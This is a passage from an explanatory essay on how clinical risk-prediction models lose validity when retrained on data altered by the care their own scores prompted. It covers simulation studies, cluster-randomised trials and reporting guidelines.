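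One example is a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. The first model assigns a higher risk to patients who take it, so doctors take them off the drug. The data used to train the second model still list these patients as taking the drug, but their outcomes were recorded after doctors stopped it. The second model therefore underestimates the drug's danger, and doctors who rely on that model may leave patients on the drug.

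If developers keep replacing the model in this way, each score determines the next. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 40%, and staff give more help to patients with higher scores, so that each point of score lowers the risk by 0.6 points:

next score = 40% − 0.6 × current score

The first score is 40%, so staff give a lot of help and the risk falls to 16%. The retrained model gives a score of 16%, so staff do less and the risk rises to about 30%. With further retraining, the risk moves to about 22%, then 27%, and eventually settles at 25%. At that point the model correctly predicts the risk that remains after staff respond to its score. It will pass a calibration check, but if a manager takes the 25% as a reason to stop the help, the risk will return to 40%.

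Liley and colleagues prove that the scores end up alternating between two values if staff respond too strongly, meaning that an extra point of score lowers the risk by a point or more near the level where the scores would otherwise settle. The proof assumes that developers use only the latest data, that each round has new patients, and that staff keep responding in the same way. Even when the scores do settle, they generally don't lead to the best use of a limited budget.

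The home visits alternate in the same way, although allocating them by ranking is more abrupt than the gradual response in the proof. After the manager moves the visits to group B, the new data show risks of 40% for group A and 5% for group B, so the visits return to group A under the next model. The following year's data again show 13% and 15%, and the visits go back to group B. Bad outcomes alternate between 280 and 449, and their average of 364 is the same as if the manager had allocated the visits at random.

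Training on all past years would help in this example, because the single bad year would stay in the data as evidence of group A's untreated risk. The visits would stay with group A for 17 years before the good years outweighed the bad one and the model repeated its mistake. Liley and colleagues also suggest using older data, but note that developers may struggle to tell whether an old model has become inaccurate because of interventions or because the patients or their illnesses have changed.

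Another proposal is to keep the old score and the care it prompts, and use the new score only to add care. The new score then stays valid because the care it assumes continues. The drawback is that each update adds another round of interventions, which raises costs.

They also suggest a held-out group for whom nobody calculates a score, and they assume that these patients receive no intervention. That assumption is false in a programme with unrecorded visits, because workers who see no score will still visit the patients who worry them. A model trained on the held-out group will therefore again give risks of 13% and 15%. Withholding the score removes only the bias that the model introduced. To remove the earlier bias as well, the programme would have to withhold or randomise the visits themselves.

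### How much accuracy retraining costs

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used intensive care records from Boston to simulate retraining. They divided the records into ten periods of equal length, trained a model on one period to predict death, and pretended that doctors used it in the next. They changed a set share of the deaths among patients the model had flagged to survivals, as if the alert had saved those patients. They then retrained the model on the altered data and repeated the process.

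Even when alerts saved only 5% of these patients, one retraining lowered discrimination from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. False alarms were common even before retraining because the researchers had set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. After retraining, the models also tended to underestimate risk.

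Successful treatment may not explain the whole loss. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly unflagged survivors to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. If 10% of patients die, this neglect changes about four labels per 1,000 patients from survival to death, while successful alerts change four or five from death to survival.

The researchers tried adding a feature that showed whose care the model had changed, and they tried dropping those patients from the data. Neither repair fully restored specificity. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the final published study, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

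A model can also affect the data used to train a different model, and its alerts are an unrecorded intervention if the second model's developer doesn't know about them. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues assumed that a hospital used alerts for kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alerts prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's discrimination fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

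Colacci and colleagues based more realistic simulation settings on a real deployment, CHARTwatch. From their survey and a review of patients' charts, they judged that it most closely matched a scenario in which 10% of correct alerts prevent the outcome. They estimated that each retraining would then lower discrimination by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. Each loss is much smaller than the one in the Boston simulation, even though a larger share of alerts prevented the outcome in their scenario, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model and how researchers set up the simulation.

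They also tried to repair the data by removing every patient who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, since the alert might have prevented the deterioration. This seemed to protect discrimination, but removing only patients who did well would make the retrained model overestimate risk, as in the earlier septic shock example.

The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of intensive care records in which repeatedly updating a model could increase false alarms while discrimination, the usual summary of accuracy, appeared stable. In that study, retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone.

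### Comparing outcomes with and without the model

To find out whether a model helps, a programme has to compare the outcomes of patients whose carers use it with those of similar patients whose carers don't. van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen clinics or staff get the model and the others carry on as before. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring deals mostly with predictive performance, and checking that wouldn't reveal a harmful model that stays accurate.

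Such a trial doesn't need a contact log. If every clinic had the same mix of patients as groups A and B, about 22% would have a bad outcome in clinics that followed the score and 14% in the others, whether or not anyone recorded the visits. The trial would have to count every patient, including those with low scores. It would show whether using the score is better than leaving the choice to workers, but it wouldn't show anyone's untreated risk.

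Overrides would still make the trial understate the model's effect. If workers in the model's clinics ignored the score half the time, the difference between the clinics would shrink from 8 points to about 4, and a programme that later enforced the score would do more harm than the trial had found. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, which would also help explain a fall in accuracy. Mount Sinai's summary of the retraining simulations, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, quotes the lead researcher's advice that health systems track every patient whose care a prediction has affected.

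The main objection to trials is that they are slow and expensive. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, warns that a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends. It cites the 2016 change in the official definition of sepsis and argues that a trial running through such a change would face "catastrophic confounding". That seems too strong, because a new definition would reach both sets of clinics at once and a comparison of deaths would still be fair. However, the results might be less useful for predicting how the model would perform afterwards.

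Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper than running a trial, but other changes in care can distort the comparison, as in the Karnataka clinics that adopted 99DOTS and daily doses together. If a trial is impossible, the programme can at least track outcomes and treatment rates separately for patients with high and low scores. A rise in bad outcomes among low-scoring patients just after their visits stop would be a good reason to restore the visits while someone investigates.

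### What the guidelines ask about treatment

TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for reporting prediction models, calls for details of any treatments patients received and how researchers handled them in the analysis, where relevant. This would make it easier to notice, for example, that the QRISK3 analysis ignored statins started during follow-up. The checklist is less useful for unrecorded care, because researchers can report only the treatments they know about. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the checklist doesn't require researchers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect its later performance.

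People appraising published models can use PROBAST+AI (2025) to assess the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, and to judge whether a model suits their purpose. An appraiser could object on that last ground if a model estimates risk under current care but its developers recommend it for deciding who should lose a visit, though the appraiser would first have to notice the mismatch.

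van Geloven and colleagues want the guidelines for developing, reporting and evaluating models to address this mismatch directly. Developers would name the treatment decision that a model is meant to support before they build it, and then estimate the kind of risk that the decision requires. For the home visits, they would have to state whether the 13% assumes that the visits continue. If they didn't know how many patients in group A had received visits, they would have to say that too, and the manager would have a reason to ask the workers before moving any.
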